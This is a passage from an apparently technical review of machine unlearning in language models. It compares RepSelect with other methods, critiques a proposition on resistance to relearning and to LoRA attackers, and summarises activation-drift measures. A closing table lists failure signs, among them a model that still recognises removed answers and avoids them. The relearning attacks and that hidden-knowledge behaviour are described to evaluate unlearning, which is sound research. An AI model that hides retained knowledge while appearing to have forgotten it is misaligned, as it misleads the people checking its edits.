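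The competitors scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on MMLU at every KL budget. At a budget of 0.3, all the methods had changed predictions on WikiText equally, but only RepSelect had badly damaged the model's general knowledge. Matching methods on one kind of text therefore doesn't guarantee that they disrupt other text equally. RepSelect edits low-variance directions, which may matter more for the specialised knowledge in MMLU than for typical Wikipedia sentences. It still has a clear lead at budgets up to 0.03, where its MMLU scores are similar to the others'.

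The sweep also limits what one can conclude from CIR's 50 runs. With RepSelect, loosening the disruption budget kept lowering the probability after relearning, even at budgets where MMLU had barely changed, so relearning does not always undo the forgetting gained through extra disruption. The scores and methods differ, but the 0.1% threshold evidently does not hold in general.

### Testing Proposition 1

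Sondej and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why RepSelect should resist relearning. Let G be the summed forget gradient, with singular values σᵢ. Their Proposition 1 assumes that unlearning leaves the top k input directions alone and that the relearning update is cG, a multiple of the original forget gradient. The share of the relearning update's squared size that lies outside the top k directions is then

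ε = Σ σᵢ² (for i > k) / Σ σᵢ² (for all i).

They conclude that only this share of the relearning update can interfere with the unlearning. The formula is correct, but a small share can still undo the whole edit.

Suppose G has singular values of 10 and 1, and the filter removes the first direction. Unlearning then subtracts 1 along the second direction. Relearning with c = 1 adds 10 along the first direction and 1 along the second. Only about 1% of the relearning update's squared size is along the second direction, but that component is exactly opposite to the unlearning update and cancels it. Under the proposition's assumptions, this cancellation always happens because the unlearning update is a filtered copy of G.

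A small ε makes reversal less efficient. If the relearning update has the same total size as the unlearning update, it reverses a fraction √ε of the edit, or about 10% in this example. Longer training can reverse more. Training could also bring the answers back without changing the edited directions, by raising the answers' probability through the top directions.

The assumption about the relearning update is also doubtful. Relearning starts from the edited model, where the removed answers are unlikely and so produce larger gradients than before the edit. These gradients keep changing as training continues. An editor could test the assumption by measuring the cosine between G and the actual update at several points during relearning.

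A corollary extends the claim to attackers who train a LoRA adapter. Under this corollary, a sufficiently small adapter will lie entirely within the top directions and so won't overlap with the edit. But standard LoRA initialises the input-side matrix randomly. In Llama-3.2-3B, Sondej and colleagues found only 13–16% of an adapter's squared size within the top 50 of the 400 components they analysed, close to the 12.5% expected from an even spread.

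The RepSelect paper also argues that the method protects retain text to the extent that the text's activations lie within the removed directions. In the paper's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of the retain variance lay beyond the top 400 directions, so this guarantee covers only a small part of that variance. The relearning experiments are much better evidence for RepSelect than this guarantee is.

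### Measuring drift inside the model

Tests of answers can't show whether an edit changed the knowledge itself or only the last steps towards the output. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, therefore compare activations from the original, unlearned and relearned models. They use five measures:

- PCA similarity compares the directions of the principal components.
- PCA shift tracks how far the activations have moved as a group.
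- CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares which inputs have similar activations in each model.
- Fisher information shows whether the loss has become more or less sensitive to the weights.
- Mean PCA distance summarises the drift in a single number.

Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses knowledge it was meant to keep, and reversible if brief relearning restores the removed content. The goal is forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible, and they found only one case that seemed to achieve this.

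Single unlearning requests were mostly reversible. In Yi-6B, accuracy on the forget set started at 78.9% and, with two of the methods, returned to about 77% after unlearning and relearning. The activations had hardly drifted, which suggests that the content was still there. Long sequences of requests sometimes caused a general collapse. Relearning reversed only some of these collapses, and the drop in accuracy alone could look the same whether or not the collapse was reversible.

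In these tests, Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set. This teaches the model the removed content again, so recovering that content is weaker evidence that the model still had it. Recovery was slower when they retrained on the same amount of retain-set text or unrelated text.

Small drift can also mislead, because it could mean either that the model is only hiding the content or that the edit was selective. Measures based on the leading principal components would probably show little change after a RepSelect edit, which mostly avoids those components. CKA also gives more weight to high-variance directions. Relearning on related text can help distinguish hiding from a selective edit, and measuring drift separately on forget and retain text shows whether the change is confined to the target.

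### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The content returns after relearning on text that doesn't contain it | The edit mainly damaged shared directions, which the related text repaired |
| The method reaches its disruption limit before removing much | Most of the update spills over onto general text |
| Forgetting reverses during the unlearning run | Retain-set training is repairing the directions that unlearning damages |
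| WikiText scores hold steady, but MMLU, arithmetic or rare facts get worse | The edit damaged directions that ordinary text seldom uses |
| Average scores hold steady, but neighbouring facts change | The filter missed directions that the target shares with its neighbours |
| The model can't produce the answer but picks it from a list | The edit suppressed the output and left the knowledge in place |
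| Multiple-choice accuracy is clearly below guessing | The model still recognises the right answer and avoids it |
| The content stays away, but retained knowledge doesn't recover either | The edit damaged the model generally |
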